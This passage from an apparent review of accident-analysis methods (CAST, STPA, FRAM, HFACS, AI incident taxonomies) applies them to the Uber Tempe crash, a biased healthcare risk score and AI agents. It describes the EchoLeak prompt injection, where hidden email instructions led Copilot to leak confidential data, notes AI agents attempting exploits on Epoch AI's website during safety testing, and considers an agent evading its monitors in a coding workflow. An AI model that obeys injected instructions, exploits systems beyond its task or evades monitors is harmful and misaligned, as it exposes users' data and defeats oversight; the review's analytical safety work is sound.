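These are more useful than an instruction to "remove the bias", because they cover the people who approved the model and the information they needed as well as the software. Some of the reasoning is less well supported. Walsh and Schulker cite no interviews with the doctors or engineers, so their statement that the doctors trusted the model is a plausible inference rather than a finding. They also attribute the engineers' choice partly to the lack of a better measure, yet they recommend one. Both could be right if hospitals had the clinical data and the engineers had only claims, but Walsh and Schulker don't establish this. Because doctors can count only the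 conditions they have diagnosed, patients who seldom see a doctor would probably still look healthier than they are, though perhaps by less than before.

### Losses and hazards in 100 incidents

Walsh and Schulker also coded 100 incidents from the same database, using only cases where AI had caused tangible harm or a near miss. They found 7 kinds of loss and 14 hazards. The most common losses were death or injury and damage to property. These occurred mostly with mobile AI systems, but also with systems that support medical decisions. A common hazard behind them was failure to keep a minimum separation, which fits the Tempe crash. Loss of freedom and loss of income or benefits were also common. They arose mainly from systems that support social, judicial and workplace decisions, often because the system led to sanctions or withheld benefits.

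They concluded that the losses and hazards were not specific to AI, although the unsafe control actions, the scenarios behind them and the solutions might be. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to borrow methods from other industries, but it follows partly from how STAMP defines its terms. STAMP defines a hazard as a state of the whole system and leaves out its causes, so two aircraft flying too close together and a driverless car hitting a pedestrian both count as lost separation. The way the sample was selected also matters, because it would have excluded any AI-specific harm that was hard to classify as tangible.

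### Reusing a control structure drawn before the accident

Engineers can also apply STAMP before anything goes wrong, using STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis). They define the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, look for control actions that could be unsafe, and work out scenarios that would lead to them. For each action they consider four possibilities: the controller doesn't take it, takes it when doing so would cause a hazard, takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continues it for too long or stops it too soon.

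The one-second pause at Tempe shows why it helps to go through all four. The pause reduced the danger of needless hard braking but created a danger that the car would brake too late. A team using STPA would have had to consider both dangers.

Leveson's best evidence for the approach comes from a fertiliser plant. Before the plant opened, a team used HAZOP, an established method in which experts look for deviations from normal operation. The team produced 436 actions but missed a valve problem that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. A second team then used STPA on the same design and found the problem with less than half the people and time. Neither team knew about the fire, so the test was fair in that respect, but it covered only one plant, and John Thomas, who co-wrote the study, also wrote the STPA handbook with Leveson. The study also tested how well STPA predicts problems, which tells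 us little about how well CAST explains an accident. Leveson accepts that scientific evaluation in the process industry is only beginning.

CAST and STPA use the same kind of control structure diagram. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, therefore proposes that companies developing the most capable AI models draw one in advance. After a serious incident, investigators could begin a CAST analysis quickly, using the existing diagram and list of unsafe control actions. They could also check whether the earlier analysis had anticipated what happened. The preparation need not take much staff time. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

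Reusing an old diagram to save time after an AI incident is still only a proposal. Investigators might also trust the diagram too much. If a company's engineers overlooked a controller when they drew it, investigators who start from it could easily overlook the same controller.

### What lies outside the frame

Kroll and colleagues think STAMP is a promising tool for AI, but they warn that an analysis "is only valid inside the frame it draws". Even inside that frame, the analyst has to replace what really matters with something easier to represent. They add that more detail makes this worse in one respect, because people are more likely to take a detailed analysis as proof that a system is safe.

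The analysis of entry 124 shows how this can happen. Walsh and Schulker drew their boundary around the healthcare system, and their diagram includes no insurer, regulator or legislator. They list the shortage of programme places among the events, but none of their four recommendations would add any. If the number of places is fixed, a fairer model would move some of them to sicker Black patients from other people, who might also be ill. The analysis leaves out the decision about how much to spend on the programme. Another analyst might have included it, and researchers would need experiments to find out how far CAST users agree on such choices.

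The warning about false assurance applies more to STPA than to CAST, because an accident analysis isn't a test that anyone passes. A CAST analyst also starts from a loss that has happened, so the analysis always includes at least one important harm. But focusing on that loss can lead the analyst to overlook others. Walsh and Schulker recorded only death or injury, although unequal access to care is arguably a loss even when the patient is not physically harmed.

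Part of the answer is to let more people define the losses. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) adapted STPA for AI and recommend drawing on existing lists of algorithmic harms, on regulations and on research with affected communities. Their own analyses included losses of privacy, autonomy and creativity. Kroll and colleagues worry, though, that describing social harms in the language of safety engineering may narrow how people think about them. It would also help if analysts stated where they drew the boundary and whom they left outside it.

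### When the controller is a learned model or an agent

The model's row is a weak spot in the table for entry 124. The administrators, engineers and doctors had reasons for what they did, but the "reason" listed for the model, that it predicted claims instead of needs, describes the engineers' choice. It makes little sense to ask why an action seemed reasonable to such a model.

An analyst may also be unable to read the controller's process model. In conventional software, this model can consist of variables with known meanings, and the logs from the Tempe car recorded how the software had classified the pedestrian at each moment. A large neural network seldom has internal variables that are this readable, so the analyst usually has to infer what the network was responding to, for example by rerunning it on altered inputs.

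It is sometimes unclear whether a model is a controller. Leveson argued in 2004 that software which only gives advice still controls the process indirectly, so its errors can cause accidents. Rismani and colleagues treat the role as dependent on context. One of their cases was a Dutch system that warns of sepsis in premature babies. Clinicians make the final decision, but if a hospital requires them to use the system, the system constrains them and becomes a controller in practice. Another was a learning algorithm for an artificial pancreas, which is clearly a controller because it sets insulin doses with no human involved. The model in entry 124 had both roles. It decided for patients above the 97th percentile and only referred those between the 55th and the 97th.

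How an analyst assigns these roles can affect who gets the blame. If the analyst treats the Tempe operator as the controller and the car as what she controlled, the crash looks like her failure. Kroll and colleagues describe her as a "moral crumple zone", a person who absorbs the blame when a larger system fails. If the analyst treats the operator and the software as two controllers of the same car, the analyst has to explain how they were supposed to share the braking. That explanation has to cover the engineers' decision to restrict the software's braking because they were counting on her.

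Mylius includes agents built on large language models among possible controllers. They fit Leveson's definition fairly well, since an agent has a task, tools to act with and ways of observing the results. But an analyst has to list a controller's possible actions, and that list is long for an agent that can browse the web and run code. AI agents under safety testing attempted exploits on Epoch AI's website, which a diagram drawn before the test would probably not have included.

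The system can also change after the analysis. Rismani and colleagues identify a class of scenarios they consider unique to AI, in which retraining, updates or wider use outpace the existing safeguards. A control structure for an AI system should therefore state its date and the model version it describes. After an incident, investigators should redraw the structure from logs of what the agent did and what information it had at each point.

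## FRAM: accidents from the variation of ordinary work

An analyst using CAST starts from a loss and looks for the inadequate control. Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher, thinks the analyst should first find out how the same work goes when there is no loss. His 2004 Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) is a way of modelling that ordinary work and tracing how small variations in it can combine to cause an accident.

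### One source for success and failure

Hollnagel (2018), in *The Functional Resonance Analysis Method*, argues that things go wrong for the same reasons they go right, whereas investigators usually assume the reasons differ and look for a malfunction to fix. Nobody can specify work in complete detail, so people and organisations keep adjusting what they do to the time, tools and information they have. Because these are limited, the adjustments are approximate. They are nearly always good enough, but occasionally they aren't. *Where the rubber meets the road*, a paper on putting clinical guidelines into practice, adds that people judge such adjustments in hindsight, as correct if the outcome was acceptable and as errors if it wasn't. If Hollnagel is right, an organisation that bans an adjustment after an accident may also lose the benefits of that adjustment the rest of the time.

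Hollnagel also thinks variation in a single activity is rarely large enough to cause an accident, or even to count as a failure. But variations in several activities can coincide and amplify each other. He calls this functional resonance, after the physical effect in which small pushes at the right frequency make a structure swing violently. The analogy is loose, because a FRAM analyst has no frequency to measure. Variations can also dampen each other, for example when a careful worker catches a hurried colleague's mistake.

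Hollnagel's variations need not tend in any one direction, unlike the drift in Rasmussen's theory. Some of them prevent accidents, so an analyst can't assume that less variation is safer.

FRAM rests on Hollnagel's view of how accidents happen, although he says it has no accident model built in because it prescribes no levels, categories or typical causes. His claim is true of the diagram, but an analyst who expects coinciding adjustments will probably find some, much as a CAST analyst will probably find inadequate control.

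### The six aspects and the four steps

The unit of a FRAM model is the function, meaning something that a person, an organisation or a machine has to do to achieve a goal. Analysts draw it as a hexagon, with one corner for each of six aspects:

- Input: what starts the function, or what the function turns into its output.
- Output: the result.
- Precondition: something that must be true before the function begins but does not itself start it.
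- Resource: what the function needs or uses up while it runs, such as staff, tools or competence.
- Control: what regulates the function, such as a procedure, a plan or other people's expectations.
- Time: when the function has to happen, how long it should take, or what it must come before or after.

Hollnagel explains FRAM using instant noodles. Waiting for them to soften has an input (noodles covered with boiling water), an output (tender noodles) and a time (two to three minutes). A half-open lid is a precondition for pouring the water. Each aspect must be the output of some other function, which helps analysts find functions that everyone takes for granted. No function in Hollnagel's first version produced the "two to three minutes", so he added one for reading the instructions.

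The analysis has four steps:

1. Identify the functions. The analyst should model work as people actually do it ("work-as-done") and not only as managers or procedures describe it ("work-as-imagined").
2. Describe how each function's output can vary. Grabbe, Arifagic and Bengler (2022), in *Assessing the reliability and validity of an FRAM model*, explain the simple version, which covers timing (too early, on time, too late or not at all) and precision (precise, acceptable or imprecise).
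3. Trace how the variations could combine. The model contains every potential link between functions. To study one event, the analyst works out which links were active at the time.
4. Propose ways to monitor the variations, damp the harmful ones and encourage the useful ones.

An analyst could keep adding functions forever, so Hollnagel provides a stopping rule. Anything the analyst can assume stayed constant during the event becomes a background function and needs no further explanation. At Tempe, Uber's decision to use one operator per car would be a background function, because it didn't change during the drive. In a study covering the previous year, it would be a foreground function.

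### Four functions of the Tempe test drive

The table models part of the drive, using the NTSB's evidence.

| Function | Input | Output | Other aspects | Variation in the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect objects and predict their paths (software) | Sensor data | A predicted path for each object | Control: the rule that discarded past positions when an object's class changed | Imprecise, then too late |
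| Respond to an emergency (software) | A predicted collision | Hard braking, or an alert and a gentle slowdown | Time: the one-second pause. Control: the braking limit | Alert too late to help |
| Monitor the road (operator) | Autonomous mode switched on | Taking control when necessary | Resource: attention. Control: Uber's procedures and supervision | Prompt at a routine handover, too late in the crash |
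| Supervise operators (managers) | Cabin video | Corrections to how operators work | Resource: time to watch the video | Mostly not at all |

The output of the first function is the input to the second, and supervision should act as a control on monitoring. The software's alert also links the second function to the third.

A list of failures would include the operator's distraction, but distraction alone doesn't explain why the crash happened on this loop of the test route and not the one before. About 23 minutes earlier, on the same stretch of road, she looked down for 26.5 seconds, her longest glance of the trip, and nothing happened. Her last glance lasted only about five seconds, but it began just before the software first detected Herzberg and ended just after it identified the emergency, so it covered the whole period in which the software was predicting Herzberg's path wrongly. The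 pause then used up most of the time that remained.

FRAM also gives the analyst a reason to look at an event that went well. About 19 minutes before the crash, the software sounded an alert because it was disengaging, and the operator took control three seconds later. The system gave an alert at every handover of this kind, but when it predicted a collision, it gave none until the pause was over. An operator could reasonably learn from the routine handovers that the car would alert her whenever she needed to take over, although this was least true in an emergency. Nobody has shown that this operator thought so. But an analyst who only listed failures would have no reason to consider the possibility, because the earlier alert and her response both worked.

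Uber tightened the timing further by expecting operators to step in only when a collision was imminent, not merely because the software had misclassified something. The software and the operator were therefore both supposed to wait until late to act.

For the fourth step, an analyst might propose an alert at the start of the pause. The alert would also sound for false alarms, and operators might learn to ignore it, so Uber would have to monitor how they responded. Managers could check samples of cabin video from uneventful trips and count the long glances. Uber's changes after the crash reduced variation in the first two functions. The software now keeps an object's past positions when its class changes, and it brakes as hard as its limit allows even when it can't avoid a collision.

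The evidence about ordinary work in this fragment comes from one operator on one evening, which is a serious weakness. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and an analyst would need logs and cabin video from a sample of those drives to know whether long glances and changing classifications were normal. It is also a stretch to call watching television an adjustment to the work. The operator may have been matching her attention to a car that seldom needed her, but a manager who watched the video would presumably have called it misconduct, and both descriptions could be right.

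### Where FRAM has the best case

FRAM is most useful when people have adapted sensibly to their conditions and nobody is clearly at fault. In one healthcare study, nurses had trouble reaching parents on the phone numbers provided, which could delay the checking and distribution of drugs. A FRAM analyst can record the delay in reaching parents as ordinary variation and trace its effects, even though an investigator looking for an error would find little.

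The method has some official backing. Fassam's *The investigator's toolkit* includes it among the methods that England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body uses. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, issued guidance on it for safety experts, *FRAM* (2024). But researchers have seldom published accident analyses that use it. Hulme, Stanton and colleagues found 73 published analyses from 1990 to mid-2018 that used one of the four main methods, and only four used FRAM (*What do applications of systems thinking accident analysis methods tell us about accident causation?*, 2019). Part of the reason may be that Hollnagel intended it for studying and designing work of any kind.

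### Coding agents and other AI-supported work

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied FRAM to a generic AI company whose engineers use an AI agent to write code. Their model has four foreground functions: developing software with the agent, generating and running the code, integrating it into the company's codebase, and monitoring the agent. Two background functions provide the computing infrastructure and set the policies. They looked for ways in which control could weaken even if every safeguard worked as designed, and found four:

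1. Safeguards drift together. Staff grant more exceptions to the rules, remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and keep the same review requirements while the amount of code grows. Each change is reasonable, but the same pressures cause them all, so the safeguards weaken at the same time.
2. The company switches to a new model overnight, while its monitoring is still calibrated to the old one.
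3. The agent's code gradually fills the codebase, including the tests. If the agent has a systematic bias, the tests that should catch the bias come to contain it.
4. The agent submits an explanation with its code. A reviewer who reads the explanation first tends to check that the code matches it, which is a less independent check than judging the code alone.

These patterns involve the whole system of people and software, so testing the model alone would not reveal them. They are also specific enough to check, and Carlucci and colleagues suggest that companies track the number and age of exceptions, the volume of agent-written code relative to reviewers' capacity, and the delay between an alert and a response.

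The patterns are still hypotheses. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents, so they modelled work-as-imagined, and they used a language model to suggest candidate patterns. They also had to set aside FRAM's usual assumption that technology varies little, which doesn't hold for AI agents. FRAM also assumes that variation comes from people and systems doing their best, which would be false if an agent were deliberately evading its monitors. The first pattern depends on policies changing over months, but policy-setting is a background function, which the model treats as stable during a single coding task. By Hollnagel's rule, an analyst interested in drift should move policy-setting to the foreground and ask what regulates it.

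*Unwritten rules of healthcare assistance for robotic systems* draws on better access to ordinary work. It uses 28 observations to build a FRAM model of wound care after surgery, in order to work out what a robotic assistant would need to be able to do. However, both studies are prospective, and neither explains a past AI incident.

### Evidence, size and agreement

Knowledge of normal work is hard to get, and most people who study AI incidents from outside have no access to it. Even researchers with access often do less than Hollnagel recommends. *Building a functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) in healthcare* (Luijcks, Bazuin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 68 studies and found that 81 percent used interviews but only 43 percent used observation.

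People who do the same work also describe it differently. *From FRAM Guidelines to Reality* (Luijcks, Marang-van de Mheen and colleagues, 2025) re-examined a study of how hospital staff diagnose and treat delirium. Of the study's 33 functions, 23 were mentioned by at least two of the groups or people consulted, and ten by only one. The analyst's decision to keep or drop functions with a single source affected how far the work seemed to depart from the protocol. Efforts to improve a process often start from that gap between work and protocol.

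The diagrams soon become hard to read. Hollnagel's noodle model has nine functions by its third version, the healthcare diagrams averaged about 23, and Grabbe and colleagues tested a 285-function model of one driver overtaking another. Slater's *Introducing Hierarchical Grouping in the FRAM Model Visualizer Sandbox* describes users "drowning in a sea of hexagons" and a software feature that groups functions. Grouping makes a diagram easier to read, but someone still has to identify and justify every function.

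Apparently, no published study has compared the results of separate analysts using FRAM on the same incident. In 2022 Grabbe and colleagues wrote that the method had not been formally tested for reliability or validity. They expected models of the same work to differ between users, and even between one user's attempts on different occasions. They concluded that the usual repeat tests are unsuitable for FRAM, and that analysts should instead make a model more trustworthy by combining interviews, observation and other sources.

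That is good advice, but it doesn't remove the need for a test. Two analysts could draw different diagrams and still recommend the same measures, and then the differences in the diagrams would hardly matter. If their recommendations also differed, a company would want to know before acting on either. Researchers could compare the recommendations without requiring the diagrams to match.

The healthcare review gives some reason to expect disagreement. Only 20 of the 68 studies reported at least some part of all four steps, and researchers understood "variability", the method's central term, in different ways. In 18 studies at least two authors analysed the data independently, but only one study mentioned measuring how much its coders agreed.

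Grabbe and colleagues tested whether a model's predictions were correct. Forty people drove in a simulator and tried to overtake. The researchers made the car in front brake, accelerate and weave, or made the oncoming cars faster, and checked which parts of the driver's performance varied more than usual. In the basic scenario without time pressure, the model's predictions were correct for 79 percent of the measured functions when the car in front was erratic and 53 percent when the oncoming cars were faster. The researchers had set 70 percent as sufficient.

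Even the better result is weak evidence for the model. Performance changed in 27 of the 28 functions measured, so predicting a change in every function would have scored 96 percent. When a lorry replaced the car in front, accuracy for the faster oncoming cars fell to 27 percent. Grabbe and colleagues concluded that tests like theirs can help refine a FRAM model but can't establish that it is valid, and that nobody should use them to make the final decision on approving a safety-critical design.

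## Fixed categories of cause: HFACS and the schemes made for AI

AcciMap, CAST and FRAM let analysts describe causes in their own words. This works well for one incident but makes hundreds hard to compare. If one analyst writes "fatigue", another "long shifts" and a third "bad rostering", nobody can count how often tired staff contributed to harm. Supporters of fixed categories therefore want every analyst to choose causes from the same list. The best-known list is HFACS, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which two researchers developed in the 1990s for the US Navy and Marine Corps.

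*The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (Shappell and Wiegmann, 2000) argues that HFACS was needed because human error played some part in most aviation accidents, but few accident databases were based on a theory of error. Officials knew that people made mistakes but not which kinds were common, so they could not aim a training programme at one kind or check later whether it had become rarer. In Shappell and Wiegmann's view, fads and researchers' personal interests guided safety work instead.

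### Four levels and 19 categories

HFACS is based on Reason's Swiss cheese model. Reason had not defined what the holes were in everyday operations, so Shappell and Wiegmann drew up a list from more than 300 naval aviation accidents. The table gives a later version, which *Human Error and Commercial Aviation Accidents* (Shappell, Detwiler and colleagues, 2006) applied to American airlines and commuter flights.

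| Level | Category | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Skill-based error | A lapse of attention, memory or technique in a practised action |
| Unsafe acts | Decision error | An intended action that does not suit the situation |
| Unsafe acts | Perceptual error | A wrong response to poor or misleading sensory information |
| Unsafe acts | Routine violation | Habitual rule-breaking that management tolerates |
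| Unsafe acts | Exceptional violation | Isolated rule-breaking, untypical of the person, that management does not tolerate |
| Preconditions | Adverse mental state | Distraction, mental fatigue, overconfidence or complacency |
| Preconditions | Adverse physiological state | Illness, intoxication, disorientation or lack of oxygen |
| Preconditions | Physical or mental limitation | A task that needs more eyesight, time or aptitude than the person has |
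| Preconditions | Crew resource management | Poor communication or teamwork |
| Preconditions | Personal readiness | Arriving unfit for work, for example after too little rest |
| Preconditions | Physical environment | Weather, terrain, lighting or heat |
| Preconditions | Technological environment | The design of equipment, displays, checklists and automation |
| Unsafe supervision | Inadequate supervision | Too little training, guidance or oversight |
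| Unsafe supervision | Planned inappropriate operations | Schedules or crew pairings that create unacceptable risk |
| Unsafe supervision | Failure to correct a known problem | A supervisor knows of a deficiency and lets it continue |
| Unsafe supervision | Supervisory violation | A supervisor wilfully disregards the rules |
| Organisational influences | Resource management | How the organisation allocates staff, money and equipment |
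| Organisational influences | Organisational climate | Its structure, policies and culture |
| Organisational influences | Operational process | Its pace of work, incentives, procedures and risk management |

Some of the distinctions between categories are subtle. A pilot's disorientation in cloud is an adverse physiological state, and only the pilot's wrong response to it is a perceptual error. Breaking the rules on rest before a flight is classed under personal readiness, not as a violation, because it usually happens outside the cockpit.

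The list also works as a checklist. A routine violation is by definition one that management tolerates, so an investigator who finds one has to look for the supervisors who let it continue.

### From an investigation to a count

HFACS coders can work from finished investigations. For the 2006 study, six flight instructors each had about 16 hours of training, and at least two of them coded each accident independently. They could classify only the causes that the NTSB had identified. When two coders disagreed, they settled on one answer. Four human factors specialists then checked the results and changed fewer than 5 percent of them.

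Researchers can count the accidents in which each category appeared at least once and use the counts to compare groups of accidents. Among commuter flight accidents, for instance, the odds of finding a violation were about five times higher in poor visibility than in clear conditions. The most common violation in poor visibility was deliberately flying by sight into weather that required instruments. A regulator can aim a campaign at a violation that specific and repeat the count a few years later.

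Comparing the mix of causes in this way does not require knowing how many flights there were, as comparing totals would. That matters for AI because Mengesha and colleagues find that usage figures are unavailable for most types of harm. The mix of causes can still mislead if journalists report some causes more readily than others.

Shappell and colleagues left out accidents with undetermined causes, and they merged routine and exceptional violations because most investigation reports lacked the detail to separate them. Leaving out incidents with undetermined causes would probably leave few entries from the AI Incident Database to analyse.

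### Four factors from Tempe

HFACS works fairly well for classifying the role people played in the Tempe crash. The table lists one factor for each level, on the assumption that Uber's rules banned using a phone at the wheel.

| Factor | Level | Category | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator streamed a show on her phone | Unsafe acts | Routine or exceptional violation | Good, but the type depends on whether managers tolerated it |
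| Supervisors rarely reviewed the cabin video | Unsafe supervision | Inadequate supervision | Good |
| Uber's self-driving division had no formal safety plan | Organisational influences | Operational process | Good |
| The software discarded an object's past positions when its class changed | Preconditions | Technological environment | Poor |

A coder could also classify the phone as a breakdown in visual scanning, which Shappell and Wiegmann list among the skill-based errors, or as distraction, which they list among the adverse mental states. All of these choices are defensible, so coders could easily differ.

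The software fits badly for a different reason. HFACS treats the technological environment as a precondition, something that makes a person more likely to act unsafely. The missing alert at Tempe would belong there. But the discarded positions affected the car directly, because the software was driving it. They did not make the operator look at her phone. A coder might therefore treat the software as the operator and record a perceptual error, but the sensors had detected Herzberg and the software mishandled the data. Most of the other categories, such as complacency or personal readiness, make no sense for software.

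HFACS has no category for Arizona's insufficient oversight, which the NTSB listed as a contributing factor, because the scheme's highest level is the organisation's own management. *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) Applications in Transportation Human Factors* (Lv, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 15 years of research, calls this neglect of wider influences a persistent problem and cites Tempe as one example. Some researchers have added a level for regulation to HFACS.

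### Technical causes inferred from news reports

In HFACS, a biased risk score, a chatbot's false answer and a car's wrong prediction would probably all fall under "technological environment". An engineer could do little with the total number of incidents in that category, which is the main reason to give AI its own categories.

Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, designed the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy for the AI Incident Database. "Open source" here means that the evidence is public. Such evidence nearly always shows what a system was for, often allows a good guess at how it worked and seldom shows why it failed, so annotators work in that order:

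1. They record the system's goal, such as translation, from the incident reports.
2. They look up earlier incidents in which systems had the same goal.
3. They use those incidents and expert knowledge to infer the likely methods, such as a transformer neural network.
4. They use earlier incidents with similar goals and methods to infer the likely technical causes of failure, such as a change in the data since training.

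Annotators mark each label "known" if they are nearly certain of it and "potential" if they are less sure but think it likely. They also link each label to a passage in the reports and can explain their reasoning in a comment. A researcher can therefore count only the "known" labels, or check the evidence for a doubtful one.

In a first trial on 41 incidents (about 12 percent of the database at the time), 51 percent of the labels were "potential". The share was probably higher for causes. Each incident had on average 1.2 goals, 2.4 methods and 3.8 causes of failure. If all the goal labels were "known", only about 39 percent of the method and cause labels were.

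Using old labels to choose new ones can spread mistakes. Suppose an early annotator guesses wrongly that a translation system failed because of biased data. Later annotators see that guess when they look up translation incidents, and may repeat it. After a few years, the database could show a consistent pattern based on one mistake. Marking a label as "potential" reduces this risk only if later annotators give it less weight.

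The taxonomy also covers only technical causes. An annotator could use it to record why the Tempe software lost track of the pedestrian, but not that the operator was alone or that nobody watched the video of her. Pittaras and McGregor accept that incidents usually have several kinds of cause, and they intended their scheme to complement others.

### Five domains from one crash

Macrae's five domains cover much more of the surrounding organisation. He divides them into 24 patterns, each with an example from the Tempe crash. The table gives one pattern from each domain.

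| Domain | Where the risk comes from | A pattern | Evidence from Uber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | How parts of the system depend on one another | New software reaches the public with few safety checks | Software could go onto public roads without passing a defined set of track tests |
| Organisational | How people manage, supervise and regulate the work | Regulators set no safety requirements | Arizona had no system for monitoring the safety of the tests |
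| Technological | What the technology can and cannot do | Designers limit a safety function to improve something else | The limits on emergency braking reportedly followed a new target of no more than one "bad experience" per ride |
| Epistemic | Gaps in what people know about the system | Testing produces surprises faster than staff can study them | Serious near misses, including a test car driving on the pavement, reportedly went unreviewed for days |
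| Cultural | Shared values and beliefs | People fear for the organisation's survival | Uber's former chief executive had called self-driving cars an existential threat to the company |

This scheme covers both Arizona's role and the software's. But some of the evidence comes only from press reports, and Macrae calls the framework provisional because he built it from a single case. It describes that case well, as expected given how it was built. Researchers would have to apply it to other incidents, such as those involving chatbots or hiring software, to find out how many of the 24 patterns recur.

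The patterns also overlap. The one-second pause before braking appears in the structural domain because it let a small problem grow, and in the technological domain because it smoothed the ride. The lack of an alert during the pause appears in the organisational domain. Examining one design choice in several domains helps to explain a crash, but anyone counting causes would need a rule for whether to count it as one factor or three.

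### Errors by AI agents

AI agents can fail in ways that pilots and translation systems cannot. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) used HFACS and similar methods as a model to propose three types of cause.

- System factors stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data, the human or AI feedback used in training, the learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to users and tools. In May 2025, for example, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.
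- Contextual factors depend on the particular use. They concern the task, the tools and the information available. A customer service agent might give generic advice because a limit on requests stopped it from retrieving the customer's order history.
- Cognitive errors are flaws in what the agent does, and come closest to the harm. They can occur in observation, understanding, decision-making or the execution of an action.

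The paper illustrates the four kinds of cognitive error with a coding agent that has to add payments to a website. The agent might overlook existing code and plan a duplicate (observation), or miss that subscriptions require repeat billing (understanding). It might build its own card form when a safer ready-made one exists (decision-making), or leave out the code that handles errors (execution). Ezell and colleagues define these errors by the agent's observable behaviour and do not assume that it thinks as a person does. An analyst can therefore record what a model did wrong without explaining why the action seemed reasonable to the model, which is difficult to do in CAST.

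They list 46 specific factors under the three types and accept that some could belong to more than one. A badly chosen reward in training, for instance, is part of the system but also expresses the task. They advise using whichever type best points to a remedy. That is sensible for one incident, but two analysts with different remedies in mind would classify the same cause differently.

### EchoLeak

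EchoLeak was a security flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant with access to users' email and other private information. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that could lead the assistant to disclose confidential data without the user doing anything. This is a form of prompt injection, in which text planted by an outsider overrides the user's or developer's instructions. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it, so EchoLeak looks more like a hazard than an incident under the OECD's definitions, but the framework covers both.

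Ezell and colleagues worked through the case using only public information.

| Type of cause | What the public evidence supports | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | The scaffolding did not filter out the malicious input or stop the harmful output | How the safeguards worked and what their limits were |
| Contextual factors | The attacker's message was in an inbox that Copilot could read | Which kinds of message would trigger the failure |
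| Cognitive errors | Copilot followed the hidden instructions | Whether it failed to distinguish them from the user's requests, or distinguished them and complied anyway |

The remedy depends on which cognitive error occurred, and that is uncertain. If the model failed to distinguish the attacker's text from the user's, it made an error of understanding, and developers could try marking the source of each piece of text more clearly. If it did distinguish them, it made an error of decision-making, and developers would do better to train it to prioritise some sources over others. Microsoft's logs and the model's written reasoning might show which error occurred, although such reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its output.

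Outsiders also cannot tell whether Microsoft's repair removed the weakness or only blocked one way of exploiting it, because they do not know how the original safeguards failed.

The framework is still useful here, because an investigator could use it to break "prompt injection" into several questions for Microsoft. But a database editor who filled in all three types from public reports would be recording hypotheses, and should mark them as such, for example with the "potential" label.

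### How categories go out of date

The version of HFACS published in 2000 had 17 categories but none for the design of automation, because the two environmental categories came later. Lv and colleagues find that HFACS still deals poorly with automated systems, where people may rely too heavily on a machine or misjudge how far to trust it.

Categories for AI will probably become outdated faster. Pittaras and McGregor published theirs in November 2022, the month OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Ezell and colleagues expect the most common system factors to change and warn that some of the factors they list may become obsolete.

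Adding a category is easy, but it makes later counts harder to compare with earlier ones. Shappell and colleagues could look for trends over 13 years because their coders applied one list to every accident. The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy has no closed list, so annotators can create a tag for prompt injection as soon as they need one. Older incidents will lack the tag until someone goes back and adds it, so a careless reader of the totals might conclude that prompt injection began when the tag was introduced.

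### What the labels leave out

A set of labels does not show how one cause led to another. The NTSB traced all of Uber's contributing failures to an inadequate safety culture. An HFACS coder would file the culture under organisational climate and the failures under supervision and operational process. The count would show these as separate factors, so a reader could not tell that improving the culture might help with all the failures.

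Macrae does describe such links. He cites reports that Uber's wish to drive more autonomous miles contributed to its decision to cut the crew. But he describes the link only in prose, so a count of his patterns would leave it out.

Some researchers try to recover the links with statistics. Lv and colleagues describe a study of 205 railway accident reports to find which HFACS categories tended to occur together. Such patterns can suggest where to investigate, but two factors can occur together in many accidents without either causing the other.

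Broad labels also hide differences that matter to engineers. Ezell and colleagues repeat an example from Paeth and colleagues in which the same self-driving vehicle has two accidents, one involving unexpected braking and the other a misidentified stop sign. A database could easily label both as collisions caused by "distribution shift", meaning conditions unlike those in training, although the remedies would differ. The database's entry on Luda, a Korean chatbot that made offensive remarks about minorities, gives "distributional bias" as the cause. With more evidence, an analyst might find a more precise cause, such as poor instructions to the people who rated the chatbot's answers.

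The agent framework's biggest gap is at the company level. HFACS devotes seven of its 19 categories to supervision and the organisation, but none of the 46 agent factors covers deadlines, staffing or the approval of a release. The system factors record a developer's choices but not the reasons for them. An investigator of EchoLeak would want to know who decided that an assistant with access to confidential data should read email from strangers, and what tests they required first, but the framework does not prompt either question. Of the four schemes described here, only Macrae's has a category for regulators.

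### Several schemes in one database

A database can use several schemes at once. The AI Incident Database's editors and researchers already use several to classify incidents by sector, type of harm, stage of development and technical cause. An entry on the Tempe crash could carry technical labels for the software and HFACS categories for the operator, her supervisors and Uber's management. Editors could also keep using an old list for some years after introducing a new one, so that trends remain visible.

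This deals with much of the ageing problem and some of the gaps in coverage, but it takes more work. Researchers can compare two schemes only on incidents coded under both, and the first trial of the technical taxonomy covered just 41 incidents. Adding schemes also doesn't add evidence. Most of the HFACS categories for management would be empty for EchoLeak, because the public accounts cover the flaw and not the decisions behind it.

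Editors would therefore need to show why a category is empty. Shappell and colleagues studied 1,020 aviation accidents and recorded no case in which a supervisor failed to correct a known problem. Perhaps there were none, but it seems more likely that investigators seldom established what the supervisors had known.

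## Do different analysts reach the same result?

A company that commissions only one analysis of an incident can't tell whether a second analyst might have named different causes, which would mean the result depends partly on who did the work. Researchers test for this by having several people apply one method to the same incident and comparing the results. In the tests so far, analysts have agreed least about the causal links in AcciMaps and generally most about HFACS categories, with CAST in between. But the tasks were much more demanding in some tests than in others, so this ranking is less certain than the figures suggest. FRAM isn't ranked because apparently nobody has published such a test of it.

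### How to measure agreement

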